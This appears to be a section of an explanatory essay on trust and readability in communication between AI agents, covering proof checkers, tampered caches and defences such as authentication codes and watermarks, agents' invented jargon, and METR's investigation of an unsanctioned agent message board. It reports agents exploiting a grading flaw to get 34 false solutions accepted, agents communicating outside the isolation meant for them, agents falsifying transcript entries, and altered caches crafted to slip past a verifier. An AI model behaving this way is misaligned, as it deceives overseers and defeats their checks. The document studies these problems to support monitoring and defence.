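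### What the proof checker leaves open

Proof checkers can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made an invalid proof of the theorem appear as checked in Lean. Running a second checker reduces this risk, since an invalid proof would have to pass both.

A more common problem is that a correct proof can establish the wrong statement. For example, it is true that if the van is at the depot and the shop at the same moment, the parcel will arrive on time, but only because the van can never be in both places at once. Rute (2025) warns that an AI system could similarly make a Lean proof look convincing by placing contradictory assumptions before the theorem. A formal statement can also leave out a condition or use a word in an unusual sense. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43%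 of proved statements faithfully expressed the original claim.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case because its statement takes one line and uses only standard definitions. If that line is right, an odd definition within the proof can't weaken the result. The intermediate theorems need more care. Several are named after famous results, but the agents proved only the special cases they needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

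Prove2Me limits how much people have to check. Before agents start, a person confirms the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the most important steps towards it. Agents can then add thousands of smaller lemmas that nobody reviews for meaning, because those matter only if they help to prove the statements the person confirmed.

The person can do this without reading Lean, because a separate agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics for the person to compare with the original. The translating agent never sees the original, so it can't just repeat what the statement was supposed to say. It may still misread the code, and the person may overlook a small difference between the two versions.

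## False messages, private vocabulary and human inspection

A receiver may understand a message without having grounds to trust it, and a message that meets both conditions may still be one that no person can read. Suppose three messages about Mill Bridge reach B:

- A cache arrives from an unknown sender. B's model can use it, but B has no reason to trust it and people can't read it.
- A cache arrives from A, which has always been reliable, with a digital signature that proves where it came from. But A runs a different model, so B can't use the cache, and people can't read it either.
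- A photograph arrives of an unsigned note in English. The driver can read it, but B's software accepts only text, and nobody knows who wrote the note.

### False claims in shared memory

A false message does more damage when other agents build on it. If A wrongly reports that the bridge is open, B may plan a route over it, a third agent may promise the shop a delivery time, and a fourth may mark the bridge as open on the shared map. Someone who checks later will find four agents in agreement, although the other three relied on A's report. Conformity makes this worse, because an agent that doubts the report may drop its objection when the others accept it.

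The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents that worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. In the first 57 minutes they correctly solved 37. One agent then found a flaw in the program that marked their answers, and the discovery spread through a library that all the agents used. Within 27 minutes the group had used the flaw to get false solutions accepted for the other 34 problems. According to DeepMind, some agents were reluctant at first but began using it under competitive pressure. Checking who had written the library entries wouldn't have prevented this, because the entries were genuine and the method they described worked.

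A true message can also become false before another agent reads it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents in the AI Village project, which leave handoff notes for later versions of themselves. One of them, running on GPT-5.4, warned that a stale note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later".

### Checking a cache that nobody can read

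If A sends a false sentence, B or a person can compare it with the council's notice. This is much harder with a cache. Some systems send both a cache and a text message, and the two may not match.

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied a system in which several specialist agents each hold part of the evidence. Each specialist sends a short text message and its full cache to a coordinator, which gives the final answer. A verifier can reject a specialist's contribution, but it sees only the text. On 65 tasks adapted from HiddenBench, with Qwen3-4B as the model, the coordinator depended on at least some of the caches. Removing an essential specialist made 10 of 21 correct answers wrong.

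Such a system does not ensure that the cache agrees with the text. When Brito and Baquero replaced a specialist's cache with random or greatly enlarged numbers, accuracy fell almost to zero, and the verifier did not detect the change because the text still looked plausible. A check on the size of the numbers detected these crude changes, but none of the changes Brito and Baquero designed to evade it, which reduced correct answers from 21 of 65 to 5. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, similar changes reduced correct answers from 47 to 16, again without detection. A filter trained to recognise altered caches did no better than discarding the same number of caches at random.

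They therefore propose checking whether a cache has changed on the way, without judging its content. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a short code from the cache, the text message, the sender's identity and a few other details. The receiver's software computes the code again with the same key. If anyone has changed even one number in the cache, the two codes will differ. The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Codes of this type are standard and well tested, so this result is expected and mainly shows that the software applied them correctly.

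The system also needs a fallback when it rejects a cache. On the HotpotQA questions, it got 45 right when it ignored the rejected cache and 46 when it used that specialist's text message instead, almost as many as the 47 it got right without tampering.

*KVMARK* puts a watermark in the cache itself. The sender's software uses a secret key to choose a pattern of plus and minus signs, then shifts each number very slightly in the direction of its sign. Suppose four numbers are 2, 3, 3 and 2, and the pattern is plus, minus, plus, minus. Adding the numbers with those signs gives 2 − 3 + 3 − 2 = 0. After a shift of 0.1, the numbers are 2.1, 2.9, 3.1 and 1.9, and the same sum gives 0.4. A real cache has so many numbers that the original values largely cancel out, so a checker with the key can detect the shift, while someone without it can't tell which signs to use.

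The checker recognised the watermark in all 1,500 handoffs tested and raised no false alarms. The shifts had no significant effect on the agents' answers. On GSM8K, the agents got 92.4% correct with the watermark and 92.0% without it. Because the pattern also depends on the question, the checker could reject 99.8% of caches saved from an earlier question and sent again. When part of a cache had changed, the checker could identify the affected layers.

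*KVMARK* proposes the watermark because the code doesn't stop a compromised agent from altering its own cache and then computing a valid code for it. But each agent also has its own watermarking key, so a compromised agent could put a valid watermark on a false cache. Checking for earlier agents' watermarks later in the pipeline solves only part of this problem.

Neither method can show that a message is true. If A has misread the notice, its cache will still carry a valid code and a valid watermark, and B will send the van to a closed bridge.

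### The Emergence experiment

People may not be able to follow an exchange between agents even when it is in text, because agents may start to use words in their own way. In September 2026, the Guardian reported that this had happened in an experiment by Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York. The experiment used a platform that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe in *Emergence World*. They designed it to study how agents' behaviour changes over weeks, since most tests last only minutes or hours.

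The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, a Russian article based on the laboratory's full report, describes eight simulated worlds that began with ten agents each. In seven worlds all the agents used models from one developer, and in the eighth they used a mixture. Most worlds ran for 16 days, and the agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5, and the agents had a bank and a reputation system.

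Agents began to use expressions that nobody had taught them, and others picked these up:

| Expression | Agents that used it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| name-first | Claude | Putting one's name to a claim and taking responsibility for it |
| clean null | OpenAI | A confirmed absence of any signal, treated as evidence |
| forge-smith | DeepSeek | An agent that builds tools for others |
| ledger remembers | Mistral | A warning that the record of past actions will affect how others judge an agent |
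| cold read | The mixed world | A check by someone with no stake in the result |

The Mistral agents used "ledger remembers" about 5,000 times, and "cold read" appeared 1,472 times in the mixed world. Copies of one model might understand each other's odd phrases because they would have produced similar ones themselves. That is less likely in the mixed world, where the models come from different makers, so "cold read" is the more interesting case. However, the count doesn't show how many agents used the phrase.

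Some whole sentences were hard to follow. For example, a Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers. A reader who knows this can work out most of the sentence, which probably meant that three reviews had made the paper more accurate.

The share of the conversation that was unreadable is less certain. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) puts it at up to half of the messages. SmarterArticles gives about 55% for Gemini agents, 50% for OpenAI's and over 40% for Claude, and attributes the judgements to human reviewers. The Insider gives 40%, 35% and 30% respectively, and says language models made the judgements by assessing whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. The Insider's account is probably more reliable because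 it draws on the full report. If so, the figures are a model's estimate of what people would understand, and nobody has yet reported a test with human readers.

### Why the agents changed their language

The reports offer several explanations for the new vocabulary. In ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, the linguist Niall Curry suggests that the agents may have been trying to communicate more efficiently and save computing costs. Tony Thorne, also a linguist, compares their language to slang and professional jargon, which strengthen a group's sense of belonging and can exclude outsiders. SmarterArticles calls the new language compression and points out that agents with a reputation to lose have more reason to develop words for trust.

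The published examples don't support the compression explanation very well. The sentence about the cold hands has 13 words, while "three independent reviews improved the paper" has six. "Cold read" is no shorter than "independent check". The reputation explanation is more convincing, since "name-first", "cold read" and "ledger remembers" all concern whom or what to believe. But the worlds differed mainly in which models they used, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. To test the reputation explanation, for example, Emergence would need a similar world without reputation scores.

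The laboratory's executive chair, Satya Nitta, said nobody had told the agents to invent a language, and Gândul's *Situație îngrijorătoare. Modelele AI conversează într-un dialect „suprarealist”, neînțeles de către oameni* adds that the agents received no reward for agreeing on meanings. The researchers state that shared jargon isn't in itself evidence that agents were hiding anything. In late September, Emergence hadn't yet released the full transcripts, so outsiders couldn't check how the meanings had developed.

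More controlled experiments show what can produce shared conventions. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, describes groups of 24 to 200 agents that met in random pairs and each chose a name from a list. They received a reward if they chose the same name and a penalty if they didn't. Conventions emerged even though each agent remembered only its own recent meetings. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), a sender and a receiver had to invent a code using only the history of their exchanges. The study compared five types of memory and found that the type affected whether the code became stable.

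Efficiency does seem to matter when agents can send only a limited amount of text. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents who each had different information handled a simulated emergency under such a limit. When they could also discuss afterwards what had gone wrong, sufficiently capable models created new languages with their own rules for forming words and sentences. New agents could learn these languages, sometimes even when their models were too weak to invent one. This suggests that people could learn them too, though *GlossoGen* raises the concern that such languages make agents harder to monitor.

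### Reading a message board afterwards

Investigators had to interpret real messages of this kind after OpenAI agents began communicating on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

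The agents did a lot to organise themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Besides "hold" and "go", the agents used signals such as STOP, VETO and "owner", but these sometimes failed and conflicts broke out.

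METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. But the group never achieved its main goal in the period studied, and METR couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Most of the messages contained English words but were difficult to read. One consisted of agent names, task codes and abbreviations joined by underscores, with the request "CAN_YOU_SHARE_DETAILS" in the middle. Agents began messages with "zz" because the listing tool sorted them in reverse alphabetical order, which put these at the top. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen something they thought would disqualify their answer. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project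 and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Access to the agents' private reasoning helped METR most, because it let METR trace a message to the agent that wrote it and to those that read it. In the examples The Indian Express reports, the reasoning was also more expressive than the messages. But METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had other AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

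Those agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand. One missed a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on GPT-5.6 Sol too. METR found no sign that its analysts had lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

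METR estimates that it had a record of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsifications would have been harder to detect.

*how good are slop vestigators* measures how well AI systems do this kind of work by themselves. It compares the conclusions they drew from the logs of another message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on a German wiki, with those of the researchers who had investigated it. The paper predicts that outside audits of incidents at AI companies will rely heavily on AI systems, so the reliability of such analysis will matter more.

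### Plain text or internal states

Despite these difficulties, METR's investigation is a good argument for text. The investigators could search the messages for a word, work out its meaning from context and correct themselves when they got it wrong. They could not have done any of this directly with caches. However, according to Gândul, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that the need to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring could limit progress.

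Latent channels can save time and computation, and they may convey details that a short message leaves out. In Brito and Baquero's system, the coordinator got 22 of the 65 HiddenBench tasks right with caches and 15 with text alone. Some of this difference could be due to chance, but caches also did better with a larger model and on HotpotQA. Brito and Baquero estimate that caches would also be faster if the specialists worked in parallel. However, each task required about 279 MB of cache, which would be slow to send between machines.

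Defenders of latent channels can also reply that readable messages don't necessarily show what influenced the receiver. If B gets both a cache and a sentence, a person reading the sentence may be reading the part B ignored. Even when agents exchange only text, B may write that A's argument convinced it when it was following the majority or using a phrase that its training rewarded.

This objection is correct about reading alone, but text makes it easier to test what the receiver used. Researchers ran such tests on caches by swapping messages. With text, someone can delete A's sentence about the roadworks and see whether B changes its route. If B still chooses Station Road, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have had another sufficient reason, such as a second message about the same roadworks. Deleting both messages would help distinguish these cases. With a cache, the experimenter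 would first have to find which numbers carry the fact, or change the notice and have A recompute the cache.
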